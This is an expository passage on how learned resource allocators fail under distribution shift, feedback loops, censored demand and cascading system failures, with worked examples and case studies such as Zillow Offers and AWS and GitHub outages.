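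For models that classified income, the shift that caused the most misclassification produced, on average, only 14% of the top-k loss caused by the shift chosen to damage the allocation. An operator who tested only accuracy would have underestimated the worst-case top-k loss by a factor of about seven. Half of the models were trained with a loss function that takes the allocation into account, but their most damaging shift also generally depended on how damage was measured. A modest change to the allocation rule, such as letting the cost of help vary from person to person, could also change which shift was worst.

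The two kinds of shift also involve different people. The worst shifts for accuracy contain many people about whom the model is confidently wrong. In the cash-payment task, the worst shifts for the allocation combine poor people whom the programme does not pay with better-off people whose predicted income is very low. Someone who earns $200,000 but has a predicted income of $120,000 adds a large prediction error but no allocation loss, because the programme would not pay that person at either income.

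Ren and colleagues constructed these worst cases by giving more weight to some of the people in existing data, so the cases cannot include a kind of person the census did not record. They also did not compare the cases with a real shift. Their method is more useful for checking how badly an allocation could go wrong than for predicting what will change.

### Long-term outcomes that arrive late

*Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2024) studied a real shift in the placement of asylum seekers in the Netherlands. The allocator assigns each family to one of 35 labour-market regions, and the objective is employment over the two years after assignment. Two-year results exist only for people assigned at least two years ago, and the job market may have changed since. More recent arrivals have only a first-year record.

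Let X be a person's characteristics on arrival, Y₁ the share of the first year spent in work and Y₂ the share of the first two years. The subscripts −2 and −1 mark averages over people who arrived two periods ago and one period ago. The standard predictor uses the older group's two-year results:

E₋₂[Y₂ | X]

It fails when conditions have changed a lot since that group arrived. The proxy predictor uses first-year results from the more recent group:

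E₋₁[Y₁ | X]

It fails when first-year employment is a poor guide to employment over two years, which can happen without any shift. The hybrid predictor combines both groups:

E₋₁[E₋₂[Y₂ | Y₁, X] | X]

To compute it, an analyst first uses data from the older group to fit a model that predicts two-year employment from a person's characteristics and first-year record. The analyst then applies that model to the recent group, which already has first-year records, to estimate their two-year employment. Finally, the analyst trains a second model to predict those estimates from characteristics alone, because people arriving today have no employment record yet.

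The mathematics explains why this helps. Bansak and colleagues treat a shift as the sum of many small random changes, with strength κ between 0 and 1. Leaving out smaller terms, the mean squared errors are

standard: κ₋₂ · E₋₂[(Y₂ − E₋₂[Y₂ | X])²] + K

hybrid: κ₋₂ · E₋₂[(Y₂ − E₋₂[Y₂ | Y₁, X])²] + K

Here κ₋₂ is the strength of the shift between the older and the recent group. It multiplies the variation in Y₂ that the available information leaves unexplained. The hybrid also uses Y₁, so it leaves less variation for κ₋₂ to multiply. K is the error due to changes since the recent group arrived, and all three predictors share it because no outcome data reflect those changes yet.

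The result assumes that shifts tend neither to continue in the same direction nor to reverse. If the recent year was a pandemic year and conditions have since returned to normal, the older data are a better guide and the standard predictor may be more accurate. Every method here would fail if a change were large enough to make all the historical data irrelevant.

The Dutch data cover about 46,000 people assigned between January 2014 and August 2018, and they show clear signs of a shift. A model trained on arrivals from one year explained 12.6% of the variation in two-year employment in a separate sample of arrivals from that year. A model trained on the same number of people from the year before explained 8.1% in the same sample. First-year employment was a strong proxy for two-year employment, explaining 62.5% of the variation on its own.

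Bansak and colleagues then assigned people who had arrived between June and August 2018 as if they were new arrivals, keeping families together and respecting each region's capacity. They repeated the exercise with altered data, shuffling first-year results for half the people to weaken the proxy and shuffling the characteristics of half the people in the older data to add shift.

| Data | Standard error | Proxy error | Hybrid error | Estimated effect on employment |
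|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10.08 | 9.39 | 7.52 | Hybrid best, proxy close behind, standard last |
| Weakened proxy | 10.08 | 13.65 | 9.76 | Hybrid ahead of standard, proxy much worse than before |
| Added shift | 12.56 | 9.72 | 8.65 | Proxy and hybrid about equal |
| Both | 12.41 | 13.53 | 12.24 | All three similar |

On the unaltered data, the hybrid's mean squared error was 20% below the proxy's and 25% below the standard predictor's. With added shift, its error was still 11% below the proxy's, but the resulting assignments were no better for employment than the proxy's. The proxy's assignments did slightly better, though the difference was within the margin of error.

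A more accurate model doesn't necessarily produce better assignments here, because an assignment depends only on how predictions compare. If a model overestimates a person's chances by the same amount in every region, the best region for that person is unchanged. If it overestimates one region equally for everybody, and that region has a fixed number of places to fill, the assignment is unchanged. Both errors still count in full towards the mean squared error. The employment effects are estimates, because nobody moved as a result of the study. The researchers scored the assignments with a model fitted to all the data, including the 2018 arrivals' later results.

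The study relied on Dutch officials having assigned people to regions almost at random, given their recorded characteristics. Similar people had therefore ended up in many different regions, and the data showed how well each region suited them. An allocator that sends every young engineer to Eindhoven would stop producing such data. A later model trained on its assignments would have little evidence of how young engineers would do in Groningen. To avoid this, an operator can keep assigning a small share of people at random among suitable regions.

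### Shortages recorded as low demand

A log often records what a system supplied rather than what people wanted. Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments a day and 130 people ask for one. The log shows 100 patients served. A model retrained on that log can learn that demand was 100 when it was 130. Statisticians call such data censored because the record gives only a lower limit on true demand.

The error can grow with each retraining. Let demand be 90, 110 or 130 on equally many days, so that true average demand is 110. With 100 appointments, the log shows 90, 100 and 100, an average of 96.7. If the clinic sets capacity to that average, the next log shows 90, 96.7 and 96.7, and the average falls to 94.4. After another round it is 93.0. Capacity drifts towards 90, where the clinic turns away 20 people on an average day. Every log entry is then exactly 90, so the forecast error is zero. (In a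 computing service, under-forecasting can also overload the servers that remain.)

Headroom stops the decline in this example. If the clinic always provides 10% more appointments than the logged average, capacity rises from 100 and settles at about 116, because the spare appointments let the clinic record some of the demand above its forecast. It still underestimates demand, with a logged average of 105 against a true 110, because it doesn't record the demand that exceeds capacity on the busiest days. Headroom therefore improves later forecasts as well as protecting against immediate shortages, and a policy trained to eliminate idle capacity will undervalue it.

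It also helps to record unmet demand. A clinic can count the people it turns away, and a computing service can log rejected requests and queue lengths. These counts can be wrong, since one user may try five times and another may not ask at all. Where no such record exists, an analyst can mark each full day as "at least 100" and fit a demand distribution that makes those readings likely. The fit depends on an assumption about the shape of demand above 100, which the analyst cannot check from the log.

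Dropping the full days is riskier. Some systems discard censored readings, including SmartHarvest, which lends out idle processor cores. In the clinic, though, this would leave only the days with 90 patients, and the model would reach the wrong answer in one step. Discarding works only if the system then adds enough capacity to measure demand on busy days.

### Predictions that change outcomes

The clinic's forecast sets its capacity, capacity limits what the log records, and the log is used to train the next forecast. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of such loops under the name performative prediction, which covers any prediction whose use changes the data it is meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work since then and gives the example of a navigation app that predicts the fastest way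 home from a concert. If enough drivers take that route, it becomes congested and is no longer the fastest.

Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining fits a new model to D(θ), and using that model changes the data again. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has lower error when each is judged on the data it produces. A stable model need not be optimal, and finding an optimal one is usually much harder because it requires accounting for how the world would respond to models nobody has deployed.

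Repeated retraining is guaranteed to settle if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the training loss curves upwards around its minimum, and the smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so a smaller εβ/γ guarantees faster settling. If εβ/γ is 1 or more, the theorem does not guarantee that the model settles. It also does not directly cover most deep-learning allocators, because the losses used to train neural networks are generally not convex in the parameters.

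For a model that is a single number fitted with squared error, γ and β are equal, so retraining settles if ε is below 1. Suppose an app forecasts θ cars on a route and drivers avoid routes with high forecasts, so the actual number is 180 − 0.8θ. The stable forecast is 100. Starting from 120, retraining gives 84, then 113, then 90, with swings around 100 that keep shrinking. If drivers react more strongly and the actual number is 220 − 1.2θ, the stable forecast is still 100, but starting from 110 gives 88, then 114, then 83. Each retraining now makes the forecast worse, although each model fits the latest data perfectly.

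Including older data in retraining can reduce these swings. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. In the route example with strong reactions, training on an equal mix of the last two rounds makes the swings shrink instead of grow. But the model then responds more slowly when conditions really have changed, so the best amount of history depends on whether feedback or outside events pose the greater risk to the operator.

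Retraining can also settle on a bad allocation. In the clinic, each retraining with no headroom removes a third of the remaining distance to 90, so it settles there smoothly. The result is performatively optimal because its error is zero, and no model can have a lower one. But that error only compares the forecast with the log, so it doesn't include the people the clinic turned away.

Allocators that use a cutoff are especially prone to alternating between giving and withholding support. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra support. Suppose one group graduates 40% of the time without support and 70% with it, and the district supports any group whose predicted rate is below 60%. The first model predicts 40%, so the group gets support. With support, 70% graduate, so the retrained model predicts 70%. The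 group then loses its support and its rate falls back to 40%. A tiny change in a prediction near the cutoff can change the graduation rate by 30 percentage points, so there is no useful limit on ε.

A model that predicts graduation separately with and without support would avoid this problem. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly suggest predicting the risk of a bank loan at a given interest rate, because a high predicted risk leads to a higher rate and so to more defaults. Both remedies need data on similar people who were treated differently, but a consistent allocator treats similar people the same way. Neither remedy addresses people who change their behaviour to suit the model, such as loan applicants who alter their payment patterns to get a better score.

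### Zillow Offers

In 2018, Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes to renovate and resell. Its Zillow Offers division used an algorithm, with input from human pricing analysts, to decide how much to offer. The division was allocating capital and renovation capacity based on forecasts of future sale prices. On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the division and cut about 25% of its workforce.

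Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter because it had bought them for more than it then expected to sell them for. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax. Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021), so the write-down was about $31,000 per home bought. The company expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. Some accounts give a total of $569 million, but this adds the top of that forecast to the write-down, so not all of it was a recorded loss at the time.

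A buyer in this position can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average. Suppose that a group of homes are each worth $300,000 and the model is as likely to value one at $320,000 as at $280,000. Its average error is zero, but owners who know what their homes are worth accept only the high offers, so the buyer overpays by $20,000 on every purchase. A test on all the homes would miss this bias, which appears only among the homes that owners agree to sell. Less accurate forecasts would push the accepted offers further above the true value.

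It is unclear how much this selection by sellers contributed to Zillow's losses. Zillow did not mention it in its announcement. Chief executive Rich Barton blamed forecasting, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Zillow also said that a consistently profitable version of the business would have needed too much capital and earned too little on it, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

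Investors who sued the company dispute that account. Court rulings that Zillow Group (2026) filed with a petition to the Supreme Court summarise their allegations. They allege that Zillow was behind its competitors in early 2021 and started a programme called Project Ketchup to buy homes faster, and that managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. Purchases more than doubled in a single quarter, which Zillow publicly attributed to better pricing models and strong demand from sellers. Judging by its revenue, Zillow's homes sold for an average of about $387,000 in the third quarter, so a 7% increase would add roughly $27,000 to a typical offer. That is close to the $31,000 write-down per home, although 7% was the alleged maximum and the average increase may have been much smaller. If the allegation is right, a large part of the loss would have occurred even with a perfect forecast.

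The algorithm may have erred in the other direction earlier that year. Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* describes court documents alleging that Zillow missed its buying targets in June 2021 because its models underestimated how fast prices were rising. Owners refuse offers that are too low, so the company loses some business, but they accept offers that are too high, and the company then owns homes it overpaid for.

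Zillow also had a backlog of renovations, which both sides acknowledge but explain differently. When Zillow paused new purchases in October 2021, it blamed the backlog, which it attributed to shortages of labour and supplies. The investors allege that the company caused the backlog by cutting contractors' rates and the scope of their work, so that many took on fewer jobs or none. The delay made forecasting harder because each home had to hold its value for longer before Zillow could sell it. It also meant Zillow had to wait longer to learn from completed sales whether its prices were right. The company was buying more than three homes for every one it sold, so it committed money much faster than it got this feedback.

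The courts that ruled on whether the investors could sue as a group did not decide which account of the losses was correct. Zillow agreed to settle the case in October 2026, three weeks after the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, according to Bishop (2026) in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*. If the trial court approves the settlement, no trial will establish how much of the loss came from the algorithm and how much from the managers who allegedly overrode it.

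## How errors spread through connected systems

Most allocators work alongside other automated components, so a bad allocation can harm those components too. One model's output may be another model's input. When a site fails, its load may move to neighbouring sites. Several allocators may draw on the same resource, and many sites may run the same model and fail together. When one component's error or overload causes others to fail, engineers call it a cascade.

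### From one model's output to the next

Suppose a website forecasts its page requests. Each page request triggers two database queries, and each query triggers two reads from storage. The database model takes the page forecast as an input, and the storage model takes the database forecast. If the page forecast is 5,000 requests too low, the database forecast will be 10,000 queries too low, even if the database model adds no error of its own.

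Zhao and colleagues give a bound for chains like this one:

η₂ ≤ L · g(η₁) + e₂

Here η₁ is the upstream error, g(η₁) is the largest error it can cause in the upstream component's output, and e₂ is the error the downstream component adds. The connection's sensitivity, L, is the most the downstream input can change per unit change in the upstream output. If the upstream error passes into the output at its original size, the downstream error is at most Lη₁ + e₂.

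In the website example L is 2. If each model's own error is at most 5 (in thousands), the bounds for the three forecasts are 5, 15 and 35. The sensitivity matters far more than the length of the chain:

| Sensitivity | Bound after 1 component | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.99 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 50 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 5,115 |

Part of the growth in the website example comes from the change of units. If there are 100,000 page requests, there are 200,000 queries and 400,000 reads, so the bounds are 5%, 7.5% and 8.75% of the load. Errors also reach these bounds only if they all point the same way. If the page forecast is 5 too low and the database model errs by 5 in the other direction, the database forecast is only 5 too low.

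Sensitivity can also change with load. Under a standard queueing formula, a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second has an average response time of 1/(1,000 − load) seconds. Raising the load from 500 to 550 increases the response time from 2 to 2.2 milliseconds, but raising it from 900 to 950 doubles the response time from 10 to 20 milliseconds. A downstream model that uses response time as an input would therefore receive a much larger error when the server is busy, and keeping spare capacity on the server keeps this sensitivity low.

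Some connections have no finite sensitivity. The school district's 60% cutoff for extra support is one, because a tiny change in a prediction can reverse the decision. A component with several inputs needs a bound on their combined effect, not just the formula applied to each input separately. The formula also assumes errors flow in one direction, so it doesn't cover loops.

A wrong input can do more harm than a missing one. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (Amazon Web Services, 2025) describes an example. The AWS Support Center could bypass the system holding account data if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the system responded with invalid data instead, and the Support Center blocked legitimate users. This was conventional software, but a component that uses a learned allocator's output has the same weakness if it guards only against missing numbers,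 because the allocator returns a number for any input.

### Good components in a poor system

Theorists often judge an allocator by its competitive ratio, which is the worst-case ratio of its cost to the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. A ratio of 1 is perfect. A system built from components with good ratios can still have a poor one, because each component's ratio measures how well it handled the problem it received, not how much harder it made the problem for the next component.

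Suppose a scheduler packs a set of jobs onto ten machines, the fewest possible, at $20 an hour each. All ten are in one room, and a cooling controller cools it for $300 an hour, the lowest possible cost for a room that hot. The total is $500 an hour. Spreading the jobs over eleven machines in two rooms would have cost $220 for machines and $100 for cooling, or $320 an hour. The scheduler used the fewest machines and the controller minimized the cost of cooling the room, but the system still cost 56% more than it had to.

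Zhao and colleagues set out conditions under which component guarantees do combine. In additive composition, the system's cost is the sum of the component costs, as it is here. Each component's guarantee must hold for every input that the other components could give it, including inputs that depend on its own earlier choices. The best possible system cost must also be at least β times the sum of the components' best costs, where β is between 0 and 1. Then

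system ratio ≤ (largest component ratio) / β

In the cooling example, the components' best costs add up to $500 and the system's best cost is $320, so β is 0.64. Dividing the largest component ratio, 1, by β gives 1.56, which matches the 56% excess.

In chained composition, only the last component's cost counts, such as the delay that users experience after a request has passed through every stage. For a chain of m components,

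expected system cost ≤ r · d₁ · d₂ · … · dₘ₋₁ · OPT₁

where r is the last component's ratio and OPT₁ is the best possible cost at the first stage. Each d limits how much larger the best possible cost can be at one stage than at the stage before. If r is 1.5 and a chain of three components has two connections with d = 2, the system's cost is at most six times OPT₁. As before, the last component's guarantee has to hold for whatever inputs the chain produces.

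The formula doesn't include the earlier components' ratios, so improving one of them helps only if it gives the next component an easier problem. An operator also can't calculate β or d from the component guarantees and would have to establish them for the particular system, which is hard when different teams or companies own the components.

### Load that moves to neighbouring sites

Suppose four sites can each handle 100 units of load and each carries 80. If one fails, the other three have to carry about 107 each, which overloads them. If another then fails, the last two have to carry 160 each. With n equal sites, the system can lose one without overloading the rest only if utilisation is at most (n − 1)/n, which is 75% for four sites and 90% for ten.

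A learned allocator can easily use up the spare capacity that a group of sites needs to absorb a failure. If a site's logs contain no failure at a neighbouring site, a policy trained on them has no evidence that the site's spare capacity is useful. The policy might raise utilisation from 70% to 80%, which would save money every day but leave the group of four unable to absorb a failure. The site's own measurements would show the saving but not the group's lost ability to absorb a failure.

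GitHub's Actions service, which runs automated jobs for developers, had a cascade of this type on 6 August 2026. GitHub (2026) reports that a routine update briefly reduced capacity at one site. Traffic shifted to the remaining sites, which were already close to their limits, and overloaded them. Engineers rolled the update back and confirmed that its contents weren't at fault. A bug slowed recovery by giving machines jobs that were no longer valid, which they kept retrying instead of taking new ones. The incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. GitHub's account describes conventional automation, with no learned allocator involved.

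### Allocators that compete for one resource

Two allocators can each make a reasonable decision and still conflict. If a pool has 20 spare servers, two autoscalers may each count all 20 as available and claim 15. Adding a second controller can also make a stable system unstable. Suppose two controllers are set to keep the same queue at 100 requests. At 120, each removes 20, and the queue falls to 80. Each then adds 20, and it returns to 120. Either controller alone would have corrected the queue in one step, but with two the queue swings indefinitely, and with three the swings double each time. Automatic guardrails that correct for each other can oscillate in the same way.

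Much of the experimental evidence on interacting learned controllers comes from mobile networks. The Open RAN standards let a network operator install control programs, known as xApps, from different companies. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reviews 106 papers and divides conflicts into three types. In a direct conflict, two programs set the same parameter to different values. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that affect the same outcome. In an implicit conflict, one program harms an outcome it isn't designed to control, as when a program that saves energy by switching off radio units leaves another unable to deliver guaranteed bandwidth.

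Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025), in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, simulated an indirect conflict between two reinforcement-learning programs. One set transmission power and the other assigned blocks of radio spectrum to users. A user's data rate depends on both choices and on interference from nearby transmitters, so each program changes the conditions in which the other operates, causing a distribution shift. The researchers trained a scheduler to choose which programs to run, based on current conditions and the operator's goal. The network carried more data with the scheduler than with both programs running uncoordinated, and it carried the most when the scheduler could also choose from a set of baseline programs. The two learned programs conflicted in some conditions and worked well together in others, so a single joint test would not show whether they are compatible.

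Conflict is weaker when programs share a goal. *PACIFISTA* (2024) compared three reinforcement-learning programs designed to improve the same service. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to measure how differently they behaved. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For two programs that divided spectrum between services, the distance was 0.11 for their divisions and at most 0.14 for the resulting performance.

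Even programs with opposed goals may do limited harm. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) studied two programs on a radio network emulator, one assigning as little spectrum as possible to save energy and the other assigning more to increase speed. Their allocations differed greatly, but data rates and queues differed less because of the radio and traffic conditions in the test. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, the connection from allocation to service had low sensitivity, though heavier traffic would probably raise it.

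These results do not cover implicit conflicts, which are the hardest to notice. Wadud and colleagues find few end-to-end evaluations of these conflicts and a shortage of labelled data for testing detectors. They also warn that learning programs with competing goals can reach unstable equilibria, which fixed priority rules cannot resolve. Operators may have to manage many such programs, since suppliers already design Open RAN controllers for hundreds of xApps.

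Congestion controllers face a similar problem on shared links. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) explains how a controller trained alone on a link misinterprets the delays and losses caused by competing traffic. One data flow may hold its rate while another slows down, and the unequal split persists. *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* (2024) applied the obvious remedy, training a controller called Astraea in competition with other flows like itself, and reported that flows reached a fair split up to 8.4 times faster than with earlier methods. Fair queuing in the published code may have contributed to such results. Mazilu and colleagues' tests also showed that this training did not prepare Astraea to share a link with Cubic.

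*SOL* (2022) notes that each server in a cloud data centre runs many management programs, typically written by different teams. AI agents now make decisions there too. According to *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (2026), agents and human operators plan and act independently on the same cloud resources, and the only coordination is that the provider rejects invalid operations. That check would not catch two valid operations that conflict, such as one agent deleting idle servers that another was keeping for the evening peak.

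### Sites that share a model

Running one model at every site simplifies maintenance, but it removes the independence that makes multiple sites useful. Suppose ten sites each have a 1% chance of a seriously bad allocation in a given week. If the sites fail independently, the chance that three or more fail in the same week is about 1 in 8,800. If they share a model and meet the conditions it can't handle in the same week, the chance that all ten fail together could be as high as 1 in 100. Each site's average failure rate is the same in both cases, so a site-by-site reliability report would not show the difference.

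Failures do more damage when they happen at every site at once, because no healthy site can take the displaced load. If every site switches to a fallback that needs more servers, there may not be enough for all of them. A shared model causes simultaneous failures only when the sites also meet the same shift, which is likely for a public holiday or an app update and unlikely for a local power cut. Separately trained models can also fail together if they learned from similar data.

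### Retries and metastable failure

Many programs automatically resend a request that fails. This works well for brief, isolated faults, but it adds load during an overload. Suppose users send 1,250 requests a second to a service that can complete 1,100, and their software retries each failed request up to twice. If a share p of attempts fail, the number of attempts per second is

A = 1,250 · (1 + p + p²)

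because a share p of requests need a second attempt and p² need a third. The service completes 1,100 attempts a second, so p = 1 − 1,100/A. Both equations hold when p is about 0.49 and A is about 2,170. Demand is only 14% above capacity, but attempted load is almost twice capacity. An autoscaler that counted attempts as demand would overestimate demand by 74%, and the error would enter the training data for the next model.

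Now suppose demand falls to 1,000 requests a second. If the service can still complete 1,100, fewer attempts fail in each round, and attempted load returns to 1,000. But overload often reduces useful capacity. Servers may spend time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting, or answer retries of requests they have already answered. If useful capacity has dropped to 800, attempted load stays near 1,930.

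| Demand | Useful capacity | Attempted load | Requests that fail every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 1,100 | 2,170 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,930 | 200 |

The last two rows have the same demand, but in the last row the overload keeps useful capacity low, which sustains the overload. This is a metastable failure, an overload that continues after the event that triggered it has ended. An operator who looked only at demand and rated capacity would expect the service to be healthy.

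Bronson and colleagues gave such failures a common framework in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), based on years of operating large systems. Brooker (2021) praised the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since the problem was already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. The study can't show how common these failures are overall, because organisations mostly publish reports on severe incidents and the researchers used judgement where a report lacked detail.

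They also derive a level of demand below which a metastable failure is impossible:

stable threshold = normal capacity / (w_L · w_C)

Here w_L is the largest factor by which load can multiply, and w_C is the largest factor by which capacity can shrink. Two retries can at most triple the load, so in the example w_L is 3, and w_C is 1,100/800, or 1.375. The threshold is 267 requests a second, 24% of normal capacity. The service in the example would recover at any demand below 800, because it still completes 800 requests a second. The threshold is lower because the guarantee must also cover a worse case, in which the queue is so long that every answer arrives too late. All three attempts at each request then fail, so demand is safe only if three times that demand fits within 800 requests a second. One database cluster in the study was running at 10–30% of capacity when a large trigger hit it,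 and it recovered by itself.

Most operators can't afford to run at a quarter of capacity. Huang and colleagues point out that operators choose vulnerable systems for their efficiency. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache (a fast store of recent answers) handles 90% of them. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests reach the database and time out, so the cache isn't refilled and the failure continues. A learned allocator that gains efficiency by removing spare capacity also makes a system more vulnerable to such failures, and ordinary operating data wouldn't reveal the risk. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using queueing models, simulators and test services to look for vulnerable conditions in advance.

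Metastable behaviour can take forms other than overload. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to loops of components that are each stable alone but destabilise one another. The paper describes an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active and replaced any that stopped sending regular signals. After some servers crashed, the rest became overloaded and failed to send their signals. The manager put them to sleep and woke replacements, but servers went to sleep immediately and took longer to wake. The resulting shortage overloaded the remaining active servers, so they failed to send their signals too. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed ones had recovered.

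Another cited incident began when an air conditioner failed. A thermal manager put an overheated server to sleep. A load balancer, which spreads requests over servers, treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it overheated. Both controllers were conventional, but a learned load balancer could make the same mistake if it had learned from its training data that servers with little activity have spare capacity.

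### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's account of its outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 shows several of these routes in one event. The outage began in a conventional program that manages DNS entries, which map names to network addresses, for the database service DynamoDB. The program's planner decides how to distribute traffic over load balancers, and three independent copies of its enactor apply the plans. One copy was unusually slow and applied an old plan over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for the service in the affected region.

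The addresses were missing for just over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted more than 14. Many other AWS systems depend on DynamoDB, including the one that tracks the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines. It has to renew a lease on each server regularly, and without DynamoDB the leases expired. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. Renewals took so long that they timed out, and the system queued them again. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". Engineers tried several other remedies first. Almost two hours after DynamoDB had returned, they began limiting incoming work and restarting machines to clear the queues.

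Automatic failover, a safety mechanism, then removed working capacity. New virtual machines started before their network connections were ready, so they failed health checks at first and passed them later. These changing results overloaded the health-check system, and its delays triggered failovers that took healthy load balancers out of service. Engineers restored the load balancers by switching off automatic failover.

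Although the AWS outage isn't an example of a learned model failing, it shows that repairing the original fault may not end a cascade, and that redundant copies give little protection if they all write to the same record. AWS ran three enactors in separate data centres to increase resilience, but an interaction between two of them removed the addresses. The company planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer could remove after failed health checks, and to slow incoming work according to the length of the queue.

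### The GitHub outage of August 2026

GitHub's outage on 17 August 2026 involved an autoscaler, though GitHub's accounts describe a misconfigured rule, not the failure of a learned model. Traffic reached a new peak at one data centre. Each copy of a service there ran with a sidecar, a helper program that handles its network traffic. One sidecar reached its limit on simultaneous requests, but the autoscaler didn't add capacity. Hochstein (2026), in *GitHub, autoscaling, and the component substitution fallacy*, quotes GitHub's explanation that the policy "watched host service but not sidecar limits".

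Requests backed up and exhausted the network limits of several load balancers. Many services depended on those load balancers to check users' identities, so the failure spread to all of them. A bug in client software then caused a surge of retries, which slowed recovery. Engineers restored most services quickly by moving traffic to another data centre, reducing retries and blocking the requests that triggered them. The outage lasted more than seven and a half hours.

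A learned autoscaler with the same inputs would also have missed the shortage. Even a perfect forecast of the service's load would not have revealed it, because the shortage was in a component that the autoscaler did not measure. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) reports that demand had also grown, with monthly commits (saved changes to code) rising from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April.

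Hochstein warns against blaming the autoscaling rule alone. Large systems always contain defects but mostly keep running, so an outage usually needs several defects to interact. This outage combined traffic growth, the sidecar's limit, the load balancers, the shared identity check and the retry bug. Correcting the rule would prevent an outage from starting the same way, but a different shortage could still spread through the shared identity check and the retries.

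### Isolation, retry limits and load shedding

Isolation removes the connection through which an error spreads. An operator can give each allocator a fixed share of a resource, or give critical services their own load balancers, as GitHub is now doing to remove dependencies that its critical systems share. Isolation makes less efficient use of capacity. Suppose two services each need 100 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and their demands are independent. With a margin of two standard deviations, separate pools need 140 servers each, or 280 in total, while a shared pool needs 257. The 23 extra servers prevent one service's surge from taking capacity from the other. An operator can also isolate some sites from a shared model's errors by running them on a different model or a simple rule.

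Retry limits reduce the load that failures create, but they have to be set with every layer of a system in mind. If three layers each make up to three attempts, one user request can become 27 attempts at the bottom layer. A retry budget is stricter because it limits retries as a share of all traffic. In the worked example, where demand is 1,000, a 10% budget would keep attempted load at or below 1,100, which a healthy service can handle. After the August outages, GitHub began applying retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts to traffic between its services.

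Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the order of work matters more than the number of retries. They modelled a server that could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30, with unanswered requests retried every four steps. A large enough surge left it permanently overloaded. According to their analysis, waiting longer before each successive retry removes this risk, but limiting the number of retries doesn't. Serving new requests before retries also removes it, without the extra waiting. They also proved, in a simplified model of the gaming platform's cluster manager, that delaying each sleep command until replacements are awake prevents the oscillation. The delay has to exceed the time to wake a server plus the time the manager waits for a missing signal, so if those are 60 and 10 seconds, it has to be more than 70 seconds.

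Load shedding means deliberately refusing some requests so that the rest can succeed. Engineers used it to recover from more than half of the failures that Huang and colleagues studied. In the worked example, the service can normally handle 1,100 requests a second, but its useful capacity has dropped to 800, so limiting demand to 900 would not end the overload. The operator has to admit fewer than 800 until the service recovers, and can then raise the limit gradually. On 26 August, GitHub engineers throttled traffic to an overloaded database but at first set the limit slightly too high to protect it. GitHub had no automatic way to do this, but plans to add one that limits traffic as soon as the database shows signs of stress.

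Refusals must also take little work to send and must not trigger retries, or they will add to the load. Refusing the least urgent work first helps. During its outage, AWS slowed background tasks on its Lambda computing service so that requests with someone waiting for an answer could go ahead. A learned autoscaler needs a signal that shows when load shedding is active. If it measures only the 750 requests a second that the service admits, its estimate of demand may fall, and it may remove the servers that the service needs to recover.

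## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and unreliable predictions

Load shedding and retry limits reduce the damage from a bad allocation after it takes effect. A monitor can sometimes prevent a bad allocation by checking the prediction before the system acts on it. The monitor can't measure the prediction's error before the outcome is known, so it relies on substitutes, such as how much the input differs from the training data or how uncertain the model is.

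### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a bad allocation. The congestion controller Astraea shared bandwidth well across a chain of three congested links, although its training had included no such chain. A monitor that detected the new layout and switched to a fallback might have reduced performance unnecessarily. Some prediction errors also have no effect on the allocation. If a service already runs every server in its pool, a forecast that is far too high leads to the same allocation as one that is slightly too high.

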